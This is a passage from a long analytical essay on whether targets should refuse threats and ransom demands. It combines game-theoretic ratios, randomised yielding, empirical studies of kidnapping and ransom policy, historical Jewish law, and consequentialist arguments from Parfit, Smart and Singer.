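The second ratio is below 1 when meeting the demand would harm the target less than half as much as the threat being carried out. Selten's kidnapper always meets this condition, because his best demand is a fraction *a*/(1 + *a*) of what the family would lose if he carried out the threat. The demand of 600 for a harm of 1,000 does not meet it, and that was the case in which refusal needed the least deterrence. The threats that are easiest to justify refusing may therefore be ones that a competent threatener would not make.

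When the victim is a hostage, the target's loss depends on how much the target cares about the hostage. A target who gives the hostages' suffering a twentieth of its normal weight lowers the third ratio in the button example from 20 down to 1, and a target who disregards their suffering lowers it to zero. A refusal policy leaves all three ratios unchanged, so it can only work by making *p* small.

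A target can also make it more expensive to carry out a threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the target a second button, which destroys $2,000 of the threatener's money and $1,000 of the target's own. If the target is sure to press it after the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener stands to lose $2,500 instead of $500, and the first ratio falls from 2 to 0.4. The target could then yield up to about 71 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable. This would help hostages considerably if the threatener believed the target would press the button. Otherwise, pressing it would come too late for the hostages and would only help by convincing the next threatener.

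Threateners can partly choose how large a threat to make. A larger threat puts more pressure on the target but usually takes more resources to carry out, which lowers the first ratio. According to the essay, threateners therefore shouldn't be expected to choose the largest threat they can, but how large a threat they would choose remains an open question. The computing power needed to carry out a threat would only weakly limit its size for a threatener like Freeman's aliens.

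### Yielding at random

A target who yields less than 4.8 per cent of the time is no more worth threatening than one who never yields, but still saves a few of the hostages. Mikhail Samin develops this idea in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, building on Yudkowsky's solution to the Ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the division. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts everything will get very low offers, while one who rejects every offer below five dollars gets nothing whenever the proposer thinks a smaller share is fair.

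Yudkowsky's responder accepts an unfair offer with a probability that falls as the offer gets more unfair. If the proposer keeps six of ten dollars, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, and if the proposer keeps nine, slightly below 5/9. Either way, the proposer's expected payoff is slightly less than the five dollars it would get from an even split. A responder who is offered four dollars still gets them most of the time.

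The same reasoning applies to hostages, where the fair outcome is that no threat is made. The target yields with a probability slightly below *k*/(*G* + *k*), so the threatener does slightly worse by threatening it than by leaving it alone. In the table, *G* is 100. The other assumptions are the same as before: yielding means a loss of 50, the harm is 1,000, and the threat is always carried out if the target refuses.

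| Threatener's cost of execution, *k* | Highest *p* at which the threat doesn't pay | Expected loss per threat at that *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 240 |
| 100 | 50% | 525 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 955 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 999 |

A target who always refused would lose 1,000 each time. Randomised yielding prevents about three-quarters of that loss against a hijacker who badly wants to live and would die in carrying out the threat. It prevents almost none of it when the hostages are simulated and hurting them takes only a little electricity. The smaller *k* is, the closer the target has to come to refusing every time.

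If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out a threat, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. A commenter on Samin's post adds that it may not then be a threat in the relevant sense. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying does what is best for itself whether or not the owner pays, and an owner who ignored it on principle would lose the house. A threatener that runs simulations differs from the bank if it would never have run them without the hope of payment, even if it loses nothing by running them.

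The method also requires the target to estimate *G* and *k*, and a threatener has reason to mislead it. Extortioners usually want to seem willing to carry out the threat without hesitation. But a target who yields at random yields more often as *k* rises, so the threatener would do better to convince that target that carrying out the threat would be painful for the threatener. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse.

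Repeated demands make randomising harder. Commenters point out that a proposer could open with a very unfair offer and improve it slightly after each rejection until the responder accepts. In a hostage case, a threatener could repeat the same demand without harming anyone in between. A target that yielded with a probability of 4.8 per cent each time would have about a 62 per cent chance of yielding within twenty demands. The target could avoid this by deciding once for each group of hostages and ignoring later demands, but it might then miss a genuine improvement in the terms. Samin suggests rejecting early offers, explaining the rule, and randomising only over what seems to be the last offer, which is sensible if the target can tell which offer is the last.

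Another commenter asks how anyone could announce such a rule in real life without being accused of "gambling with lives". The accusation would be accurate, but a target who always refuses also gambles with the hostages' lives, at worse odds for them. A government might still find it harder to defend a lottery to the family of a hostage who lost it than to defend a rule with no exceptions.

### Threateners whom refusal does not deter

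So far we have assumed that the threatener knows the target's policy and cares about profit. Mohr and Schmidt-Mohr (1997) conclude that committing in advance not to concede may not always work against terrorism. It would fail against several kinds of threatener.

A sadist enjoys carrying out the threat, so *k* is negative. If carrying it out is worth 5 to him, he gains even when the target never pays. If he would have tortured the hostages even without an audience, the target's policy doesn't affect whether he starts, though paying might get him to stop. Using the figures from the small-demand case, and assuming he is certain to carry out the threat, each refusal leads to a loss 950 greater than paying would and deters no one unless other threateners are watching. The result changes if he takes the money and continues, because *r* is then close to 1 and paying achieves very little.

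Other threateners are mistaken. They may never have heard of the policy, confuse the target with somebody who yields, or underestimate how much carrying out the threat will hurt them. They can learn from a refusal, but only after they have taken the hostages. This is one reason the inequality compares *known* refusers with known yielders. Someone who refuses without a reputation for it gets threatened as often as a yielder and loses 800 each time instead of 50.

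If a threatener knows about the policy but doubts that the target will keep to it, *p* is the threatener's estimate of the chance that the target will give in. When *G* is 100 and *k* is 5, a doubt of one in twenty is enough to make the threat worth trying. When *k* is 0.01, a doubt of slightly more than one in ten thousand is enough. Hardly any commitment by a person or a government is that credible. A threatener that loses almost nothing by carrying out threats can therefore keep trying in case the target one day gives in, which undermines strict refusal as well as the randomised kind. Whether the target should stay committed after the threat has been made is a separate problem.

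Threateners can also try to make themselves impossible to deter. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat believable: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and being or appearing irrational. Someone who has bound himself without regard to the target's policy will not respond to it. In the discussion of Samin's post, commenters compare such a threatener to a boulder rolling towards a car. Any sensible driver swerves, so people have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin replies that a driver should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that somebody created to make drivers swerve. That rule would remove the incentive to imitate boulders if drivers could tell the two kinds apart and everybody knew it.

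A commenter who cites work by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, thinks targets and threateners have the same reason to commit first. Targets might still gain an advantage by cooperating with each other. If both sides commit and neither backs down, the threatener carries out the threat and the hostages suffer the full harm.

The first inequality shows how many undeterrable threateners a refusal policy can tolerate. Let *u* be their share of the threats that a yielder receives, and suppose that refusal prevents a fraction *d* of the others. Then

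*qR*/*qY* = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *d*).

Even if refusal deters everyone who can be deterred, the ratio can't fall below *u*. In the small-demand case, yielding is the better policy if more than one threat in sixteen is undeterrable. If 5 per cent are undeterrable and refusal prevents 95 per cent of the rest, the ratio is 9.75 per cent, which is too high for the small-demand case but well within the limit when a tenth of the harm happens anyway. The record of human hostage-taking gives some idea of the size of *qR* and *qY*, but much less of an idea of *u*.

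The threateners who remain after deterrence probably also differ from those who dropped out. Calculating ones stop first, which leaves a larger proportion of sadists and people who have committed themselves to carrying out their threats. A target should therefore estimate *e* from threats against known refusers, and *r* from threats against yielders, who attract more of the calculating threateners who want to protect a reputation for releasing hostages. Both corrections lower the limit and make refusal harder to justify.

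### Threats carried out on a very large scale

A small number of failures can matter a great deal if threateners control a large share of the world's resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example in their Forethought essay, where 1 per cent of all resources goes into executed threats, is one case of a general formula. If a share *x* goes into executed threats and bads weigh *b* times as much as goods, what remains is

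(1 − *x*) − *bx*.

The total reaches zero when *x* is 1/(1 + *b*). If goods and bads weigh equally, half of all resources would have to go into executed threats for the future to be no better than an empty one. If bads weigh ten times as much, about 9 per cent would be enough. If they weigh a hundred times as much, 0.99 per cent would be enough, so the 1 per cent in the example makes the total slightly negative.

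The essay gives several reasons why *b* might be high. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. Others add up good and bad separately, and limit how much good a future can contain without a comparable limit on the bad. The worst things might also take fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that preventing such threats deserves a serious effort, even if it takes a lot of resources. They doubt that a legal ban would be easy to agree on, since existing laws against blackmail and extortion don't draw the line in a way that rules out the most destructive threats.

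A high *b* also makes refusal harder to justify. Suppose a threatener demands one unit of resources, which the target would have turned into one unit of good, and threatens to turn a unit of its own into 100 units of bad. If it carries out four out of five refused threats, refusal is justified only if *qR*/*qY* is below 1/80, which means preventing more than 98.75 per cent of threats. On these figures the target should nearly always pay, provided the threatener spends the payment on something harmless.

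If the threatener instead uses a tenth of the payment to carry out threats against other people, yielding leads to 11 units of suffering instead of one, and refusal has to prevent only about 86 per cent of threats. If it uses four-fifths, yielding leads to 81 units while refusing leads to 80 on average, so the target should refuse even if doing so deters nobody.

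## Checking the deterrence claim against human hostage-taking

For decades, some governments, most famously those of the United States and Britain, have refused to pay ransoms for kidnapped citizens, while others have quietly paid. France, Germany and Spain have reputations for paying. Comparing these countries gives some idea of how many kidnappings a refusal policy prevents and what happens to people who are kidnapped anyway, which are the terms that matter most in the inequality. The comparison is rough because governments rarely admit to paying, and even those with a refusal policy sometimes do.

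### When refusal should work

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe its steps. The government decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt is to fail before the terrorists secure any hostages. The terrorists weigh that risk against the chance that the government will give in, and attack if they expect to gain. The attempt may fail, the government may meet their demands, or it may refuse and leave them holding the hostages.

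In this model, refusal reliably ends hostage-taking only under four conditions. Terrorists must believe the pledge. The government must know beforehand what refusing will cost, so that no unusually valuable hostage can make it regret the pledge. Terrorists must gain nothing unless the government concedes, and security must be good enough to make their attempts fail. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice. The last makes refusal almost unnecessary, since terrorists who can't take hostages have nothing to bargain with.

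The condition about gains probably fails most often. Suppose a group gets publicity worth *v* to it whether or not the target yields. Its expected gain from making the threat is then *pG* − (1 − *p*)*k* + *v*. If the target is certain to refuse, this is *v* − *k*, so the group still gains if the publicity is worth more to it than what it loses by carrying out the threat. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) says that terrorists who kidnap for publicity almost always get it. They may also want human shields, higher standing than rival groups, or an excuse to kill someone and blame an obstinate government.

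*Terrorism and Kidnapping for Ransom* (Visser 2020), an essay against no-concessions policies, cites Lapan and Sandler as showing that refusing to negotiate is ineffective. This overstates their result. They identified the conditions refusal needs to work, and how far real kidnappers meet them is an empirical question.

### How many kidnappings refusal prevents

The main statistical evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They studied kidnappings between 1978 and 2013 using the ITERATE database. According to Visser, they compared three groups: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and a group of mostly European countries that make concessions. They modelled the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate that could change abruptly.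 Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period, the figure was 26 to 57 per cent.

If these percentages describe the difference between a country that concedes and one that never does, refusal prevents about 39 to 47 per cent of kidnappings on the more recent figures and 21 to 36 per cent on the longer series. That would be enough in the large-demand case, where refusal had to prevent a quarter of threats, and roughly borderline against Selten's profit-maximising kidnapper. It is far too little in the small-demand case, where refusal had to prevent more than 93.75 per cent.

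*Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a university press release, quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in to get one person back can expect to lose about one more, so "you're essentially trading one for one". Sandler is counting captives, not considering what happens to them. If the government also pays for the second captive, it may have exchanged one hostage's death for another's months of captivity, which many people would accept.

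Visser collects several criticisms of the study. ITERATE relies on media reports, which often contradict each other and are likely to miss secret payments. Brandt and colleagues also did not allow for where each country's citizens were. In North Africa, for example, al-Qaeda's local affiliate had more Europeans than Americans to kidnap, and the Europeans were easier targets. Finally, a group able to extract a concession may be unusually competent, and might have gone on to kidnap more people even if nobody had paid.

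Jenkins found no sign of deterrence when he compared nationalities. He used the Global Terrorism Database, which records 356 kidnappings of Americans from 1970 to 2016. The United States announced its policy of refusing concessions in 1973, after the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and President Nixon publicly rejected the group's demands. The database lists 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even though the records for 1993 are missing. The British came second with 149 kidnappings, followed by the French with 143 and the Germans with 108, so the two countries that refused most firmly had the most citizens kidnapped. RAND's earlier case studies, which Jenkins helped write in the 1970s, had also found little connection between a government's policy and later kidnappings.

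The evidence is limited because it covers only about eight cases a year, from very different conflicts. Jenkins thinks there is better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusal deters it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping without refusal deterring it if kidnappers respond to money when they get it but have other reasons to kidnap when they don't.

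The largest comparison of outcomes is *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a study by the think tank New America of 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates between 2001 and 2016. New America compiled the cases from public sources, compared them by nationality, and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The hostages included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons.

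Counts like these can't rule out deterrence, because they don't show how many people of each nationality were within reach of kidnappers. If equal numbers of Americans and French people were travelling and working in dangerous places, each American was 57 per cent more likely to be kidnapped than each French person. If there were twice as many Americans, each was about 21 per cent less likely to be kidnapped. Neither New America nor Jenkins has the figures that would settle this.

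### What happens to the hostages

New America's figures on outcomes show much larger differences between nationalities.

| Nationality | Hostages, 2001–2016 | Murdered | Share murdered | Freed, of those held by jihadist groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% | 25% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% | 33% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% | 81% (EU citizens only) |

The Islamic State held 16 continental Europeans in Syria and released 14 of them. It also held four Americans there. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. Comparing hostages held by the same group in the same country removes some of the differences between the cases, but the Americans may still have fared worse because jihadists hated America, whatever its policy on ransoms.

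France changed its approach in 2010, while the kind of enemy it faced changed less. After a failed attempt to rescue an aid worker in Niger that year, President Sarkozy's government decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that attempt. At least five of the twelve involved rescue attempts, threatened raids or reprisals for them, so the figures don't isolate the effect of withholding money. One in five attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death.

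Killing a hostage whose country refuses to pay may also help a kidnapper collect ransoms for the others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Kidnapping, Ransoms, and Sahel*, captors who hold nationals of both paying and refusing countries are likely to murder those from the refusing ones. It mentions Edwin Dyer, a British hostage who died in 2009. Jenkins similarly describes groups that kill some captives to put pressure on the governments of the rest. For such a group, an execution brings in revenue, and killing the hostage whose government has refused to pay gives up the least ransom.

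In *Advancing the knowledge of the terrorist hostage dilemma*, Mertes (2022) studied individual incidents instead of nationalities. In two analyses of terrorist hostage-takings from recent decades, he found that even partial concessions reduced casualties among the hostages and made a safe release more likely. This suggests that a government can save lives without granting everything the hostage-takers want. The main reservation is that governments choose when to concede. They may concede to groups that seem willing to bargain and refuse those that seem set on killing, in which case some of the apparent benefit would come from the kind of group rather than the concessions.

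Combining the estimates allows a rough comparison of the two policies. Assume that a paying country suffers 187 kidnappings for every 100 that a refusing country suffers, which is the figure from Brandt and colleagues that most favours refusal, and that their hostages are released at the rates New America found for EU and American captives of jihadist groups, respectively. The paying country would then fail to recover about 36 people, and the refusing country 75. Refusal would leave fewer people unrecovered only if it caused less than about three-tenths of the gap in release rates, with the rest due to hostility to America, botched rescues and other causes. This calculation does not count the harm of the 87 extra kidnappings themselves or what the kidnappers do with the money.

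If refusal does account for the whole gap, the ransoms would have to cause about one additional death for every five kidnappings to make refusal the better policy. Whether they do is largely unknown. Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a 2025 article by Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga, who studied attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. They compared how one group's attacks changed in the 90 days after it received a ransom with how the other's changed over the same period. Attacks became more frequent or more intense after two of the payments, but not after every payment. There are few cases, and the method can't fully separate the effects of ransoms from those of other income or of events that affected only one group.

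The recent war in Gaza shows how much a delay in bargaining can harm hostages, though it does not test whether refusing to bargain deters kidnapping. Petersen (2026), in *How anger and contempt affect hostage recovery policy*, notes that negotiation freed 105 hostages in November 2023 and another 33 after a deal in January 2025. The second deal had been more or less available for at least eight months, during which dozens of hostages were dying. Petersen attributes Israel's priorities largely to anger and contempt, which made punishing the kidnappers matter more than recovering the captives. On that account, a government can let hostages suffer the full harm of its refusal to bargain without having calculated that refusing would prevent anything.

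### Why the results conflict

Secrecy makes it hard to tell which governments refuse to pay ransoms. In PRI's *They'll never admit it, many countries pay ransoms* (2014), the journalist Rukmini Callimachi said that payments through intermediaries had earned al-Qaeda and its direct affiliates more than $125 million in five years. France and Spain denied paying for six journalists, but she was sceptical, partly because terrorist groups don't release Westerners for nothing. She also had contacts who knew about the negotiations, and she may well be right. But if researchers infer a payment from the fact that a hostage came home, paying will appear to work even if it doesn't. Recording a secret payer as a refuser makes refusal seem safer for hostages, and less of a deterrent, than it is.

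Public pledges are also a poor guide to whether governments pay ransoms. In *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, a paper mainly on public opinion, Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) point out that the G8 countries pledged in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, and that Germany, France and Italy paid millions shortly afterwards. In *Paying terrorist ransoms*, Davis and Wilner (2022) report that payments continued despite an attempted international moratorium.

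The United States has a mixed record of its own. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to try to free Americans held in Lebanon. Iran's allies released some hostages but took others, so they still had hostages to trade. Other governments have also made concessions on Washington's behalf. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, and Israel released more than 700 after terrorists hijacked an American airliner in 1985, though it said the two matters were unrelated. American families and companies have often paid ransoms privately. A kidnapper who knew all this might reasonably have expected to get something for an American, so we can learn little from this record about what a strict refusal policy would do.

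Kidnappers also don't always know their victims' nationality. Visser describes how kidnappers in Nigeria seized an Argentine, Santiago Lopez Mendez, in 2015 because he was white. When he said he was from South America, they thought he was American, and their attitude changed only after he shouted the name of the footballer Lionel Messi. Jenkins reports that a 2015 West Point study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton found no strong evidence that jihadists select victims by nationality.

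The best way to reconcile Brandt and colleagues with New America may be to suppose that kidnappers seize any Westerner they can find and check nationality later. Americans and Britons made up about three in ten of New America's hostages, so if only their governments refused to pay, a kidnapper could still expect a ransom about 70 per cent of the time. Paying would encourage the kidnapping of Westerners in general, and refusing would discourage it slightly, but neither policy would create a difference in kidnapping rates between nationalities. Hostages from the refusing countries would suffer for a deterrent that mostly protects other people.

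Even when refusal deters a kidnapper, the kidnapper may choose someone else. Argentina's government took a hard line against urban guerrillas in the early 1970s, so the guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions, and the kidnappings continued until the military regime destroyed the groups in a brutal campaign against all its opponents. Kidnappers in the Sahel also changed targets, though for a different reason. According to ADF's *Report Shows Evolving Trend in Sahelian Kidnappings* (2026), most victims of ransom kidnappings there were Westerners until the end of the 2010s. As foreigners became scarce, extremist groups turned to local civilians. Counting only Western hostages would make this shift look like an improvement.

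### Limiting ransoms without refusing them

Jewish law takes a middle course, treating the redemption of captives as an important duty and restricting only the price. The Mishnah, a legal code from around 200 CE, says in tractate Gittin (4:6) that people should not redeem captives for more than their worth, for the sake of *tikkun olam*, the good order of the world. Authorities have disagreed about whether a captive's worth means the price of a slave or the usual ransom.

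The Babylonian Talmud discusses whether the rule is meant to protect the community from impoverishment or to discourage captors from seizing more people. The reason matters when a rich relative offers to pay, because the payment costs the community nothing but still rewards the captors. The Talmud cites Levi bar Darga, who ransomed his daughter for thirteen thousand gold dinars. The sage Abaye replies that Levi may have acted without the sages' approval, and the question is left unresolved.

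The same passage of the Mishnah forbids helping captives escape. The majority again cites the good order of the world, while Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel cites the welfare of the captives. According to the Talmud, these reasons lead to different rulings when there is only one captive. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel's reason then no longer applies, because an escape leaves nobody behind for the captors to punish, but the majority also worries about how the captors will treat people they capture later.

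Maimonides, in the twelfth century, and the *Shulchan Arukh*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, adopted deterrence as the reason for limiting ransoms. Captives may still spend any amount of their own money to free themselves, and a community may pay more for a scholar or a promising student. Some medieval commentators also allowed overpayment when the captors threatened to kill. Others objected that captivity always endangers life, so this exception would leave little of the rule. Captors would also learn exactly which threat to make. The exception for scholars carries a similar risk. Rabbi Meir of Rothenburg, the leading scholar of his time in Germany, died in prison in 1293. According to a later account, he had forbidden his community to pay the enormous ransom his captors demanded.

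*Kidnap: Inside the Ransom Business* (2019), by the political economist Anja Shortland, describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London keep ransoms down. Overpaying in one case raises what kidnappers expect in the next, which raises the insurers' future costs. So they require clients to keep their policies secret, and they reimburse ransoms afterwards instead of supplying the cash. They also retain specialists who advise families and firms to bargain slowly, raising their offers by smaller and smaller amounts until the kidnappers believe there is no more money. Jenkins helped run such a team at the security firm Kroll in the 1990s, and the team responded to a new kidnapping about every two weeks.

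Both systems reduce the threatener's gain, *G*, while leaving a good chance that the hostage comes home. If it costs 20 to seize and hold someone, a ransom of 25 leaves a profit of 5, compared with 80 from a ransom of 100. Kidnappers with higher costs drop out, and those who remain still have a reason to release their captives. However, bargaining harms the hostage because it prolongs captivity, and in Selten's game a lower offer makes the kidnapper more likely to kill. Insurance also covers mainly companies and people with money, and works best when the kidnappers want only a ransom. A British law of 2015 forbids insurers to reimburse ransoms paid to terrorists, so the insurance market is least able to help in the cases the statistical studies cover.

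### From captives to created hostages

The cost and risk of capturing and holding people do much to restrain human kidnappers, but a threatener who copies a file largely avoids them. Jenkins considers the fate of the kidnappers the most important influence on later kidnappings, ahead of any policy on concessions. Where police catch kidnappers and courts punish them severely, kidnapping declines even though families routinely pay. Someone could run simulated hostages beyond the reach of any police force. The modest effect of refusal in human cases would then be a poor guide to the effect of refusal in simulated ones, because arrests, rescues and a limited supply of victims also hold down the number of human kidnappings.

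In one respect, refusal could deter threats to create hostages better than it deters kidnapping. A kidnapper may already hold a captive before learning whose government will have to answer the demand. Someone who creates hostages can study the target first, and has no reason to create any if the target is certain to refuse and the threatener wants only the concession. There might therefore be few equivalents of the accidental kidnappings that make the human record harder to interpret. But a threatener who wants publicity, or who tortures one target's hostages to frighten another, would be as hard to deter as the groups that Jenkins describes, and could harm far more victims.

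Price limits would transfer less well to simulated hostages. There is no customary ransom for a simulated person, and a threatener who can copy its hostages could release some for ransom, keep copies, and demand ransom for the same people again. Slow bargaining works only if holding hostages is expensive enough to give the captor a reason to settle. It could also be disastrous for hostages who experience time faster than the negotiators do. If a simulation ran a hundred times faster than real time, a month of bargaining would last more than eight years for the hostages.

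## Deciding whether a consequentialist may keep refusing after a threat is made

A target chooses a policy of refusing threats before anyone has made one, while the people who might become hostages are still safe. If deterrence fails, the target has to choose again, this time with the threatener holding hostages. The policy may still have been the best one to adopt, but giving in this once may do more good than keeping to it. A consequentialist therefore seems bound to abandon the policy just when keeping it would lead to the hostages being harmed.

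### One threat, before and after

In the small-demand case, yielding to a threat loses 50 units, refusing loses 800 on average, and hostages suffer nothing once the target yields. Suppose a known yielder receives four threats a year and a known refuser receives one every ten years. No government has clearly deterred kidnappers this well, but if deterrence were much weaker, a policy of refusing would not be worth adopting in this case. Over ten years, a yielder would expect to lose 2,000 units and a refuser 800, so a consequentialist choosing a policy for the next ten years would choose to refuse.

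Once a threat arrives, the target's response cannot affect the threats it avoided in earlier years. If it could never face another threat, yielding would lose 50 and refusing would lose 800 on average. Usually there will be later threats, so suppose that everybody hears what the target did and treats a target who yields once as a yielder from then on.

| When the target makes the comparison | Expected loss if it yields | Expected loss if it refuses |
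|---|---|---|
| Before any threat, with ten years ahead | 2,000 | 800 |
| After a threat, with no later threats possible | 50 | 800 |
| After a threat, with five years left | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| After a threat, with ten years left | 2,050 | 1,600 |

A target known to yield loses 200 units a year and one known to refuse loses 80, so a reputation for refusing saves 120 units a year. Yielding to the present threat saves 750 units. The reputation is therefore worth protecting only if the target will benefit from it for more than six and a quarter years.

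### Yielding when it does more good

Act consequentialists hold that the right act is the available one with the best results. On these figures, they would say the target should yield with five years left and refuse with ten. An earlier promise to refuse matters to them only because of the effects of breaking it.

Those effects include whatever the threatener does with the payment. The philosopher Peter Singer used this point to argue against ransoms in *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (World Economic Forum, 2014). He attributes the pressure to pay to the "Rule of Rescue", people's sense that they must spend almost any amount to save an identifiable victim, such as a trapped miner. They are much less willing to pay for safer roads, even if this would save more lives. Singer considers the rule a psychological fact, not a moral principle. Relatives can easily imagine being the captive,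 but not being one of the unknown people whom a terrorist group will kill with weapons bought with the ransom. He concludes that ransoms probably cause more deaths than they prevent, and that every government should refuse to pay them.

Singer doesn't estimate the number of deaths, but his figures allow a rough estimate of how many his argument needs. France paid $40 million in 2013 for four citizens whom militants had captured in Mali. At $10 million each, the $125 million that terrorist groups are thought to have received would have freed about twelve people. If four in five of them would otherwise have died, the ransoms saved about ten lives. The payments would then be a mistake if they led to more than ten additional killings, even without encouraging further kidnapping. That seems quite likely for groups at war, though smaller ransoms would free more people for the same money, so the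 argument would need more killings.

Moen (2011) makes a similar case about Somali pirates, whose income from ransoms rose from $58 million in 2009 to $238 million in 2010. Pirates were then holding a Danish couple, the Johansens, and their three children. Moen argues that the family would not have been captive if governments had understood five years earlier what paying would lead to. This may be true, but it is only a reason to have refused back then. An act consequentialist in 2011 had to ask whether paying for the Johansens would endanger later families, and Moen also argues that it would.

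In the comments, he allows that relatives may pay, because they might lose someone irreplaceable and would gain little from the wider benefits of refusing. He adds that a state might still be justified in banning such payments. An impartial act consequentialist can't distinguish so easily between states and relatives, since a ransom encourages pirates equally whoever pays it. If relatives may pay, that must be because they have a right to favour their own family, or because condemning people for what nearly everyone would do causes harm.

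Act consequentialists face a harder problem because threateners can do the same arithmetic. Suppose everyone knows when the target's ten years end. Threateners can work out that the target will yield during the last six and a quarter years, so they will treat it as a yielder from then on, whatever it did before. An early refusal can therefore protect its reputation for at most three and three-quarter years. That protection is worth 450, which is less than the 750 it would save by yielding. So it yields to the first threat, threateners expect this from the start, and it loses 2,000 over the decade, whereas a target that could not change its mind would have lost 800.

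An act consequentialist can do better when there is no known date on which the threats will end. If it always expects them to continue for more than another six and a quarter years, it always has reason to refuse, and threateners can rely on it to do so. Governments are often in this position, but a family that will probably never deal with a second kidnapper is not.

### Following a rule

Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules, which they assess by the results of people generally accepting them. If every government refused to pay ransoms, political kidnappers would have much less to gain. A rule consequentialist could therefore refuse to pay even when hostages are already in danger, without claiming that this particular refusal does any good.

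The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this kind of reasoning rule worship. If a rule is meant to reduce suffering, it seems perverse to follow it when breaking it would reduce suffering more. Rule consequentialists could add an exception, such as yielding when nobody will find out, but they have to consider what would happen if people generally accepted it. Threateners would learn about the exception and offer secrecy along with their demands, and the target in the example would again receive four threats a year. This is a good reason to leave the exception out of the rule, but it doesn't fully answer Smart. If this payment really would remain secret, it would save the hostage without leading people to accept the exception.

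It also matters how many others follow the rule. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses a theory on which each person should have the motives that would be best if everyone had them. He warns that some versions require people to ignore what would in fact happen, which could be disastrous. A rule against paying ransoms could be disastrous in this way for a government that follows it while others keep paying.

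### Parfit's father and blameless wrongdoing

Parfit thought that it can be right to become a person who ignores threats and still wrong to ignore one. He approaches this through a case about rationality, which he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start shooting a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the father hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family to keep them from identifying his car. If the father refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

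The father drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He then tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore asks him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks the robber to continue. Threats can no longer influence the father, and he is unlikely to note down the car's number, so the robber has little reason to do anything but leave. The father might hurt someone in this state, but he has no gun and the risk is small.

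Parfit concludes that it was rational for the father to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Ignoring the threat is unusually easy to defend here because it protects the same children the robber is threatening. Most refusals leave the present hostages in more danger to protect other people. The drug also works only because the robber can see its effects and change his plans. It would not have helped the children if he had already bound himself to shoot.

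In another of Parfit's cases, two people share an island, and one of them forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up. Each can read the other's intentions perfectly. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, partly by coming to believe that ignoring them is rational, and this ends his slavery. One day his former master forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The slave refuses and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to acquire the belief, but the belief was false. Refusing was disastrous for him and helped nobody.

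Parfit treats morality in the same way. Clare, a consequentialist, could save her own child or several strangers, and out of love she saves the child. She believes this makes the outcome much worse and is therefore wrong. But parental love generally does so much good that it would have been wrong for her to get rid of it, and she could not have switched it off in time. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing* because the act is wrong, but Clare doesn't deserve blame for acting on a motive she was right to keep.

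A consequentialist could say the same about a target with a firm disposition to refuse. If the target was right to acquire the disposition and can't lose it quickly, then letting the hostages suffer may be wrong without showing that the target is bad. Calling the refusal wrong is more honest than pretending that it helps, and it gives the target a reason to look for a disposition with fewer victims.

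The excuse is weaker for a president, who can reverse a ransom policy with a telephone call, than for Clare, who could not stop loving her child within a few minutes. Officials who could easily yield but choose not to can hardly claim that their motives left them no alternative. They might reply that such an easily reversed policy would not have deterred anyone, which is a reason to make it harder to reverse. The excuse also requires that the disposition was worth acquiring. A government that never asked whether refusal prevented enough kidnappings can't appeal to the good that its policy was supposed to do.

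### Whether a right intention justifies the act

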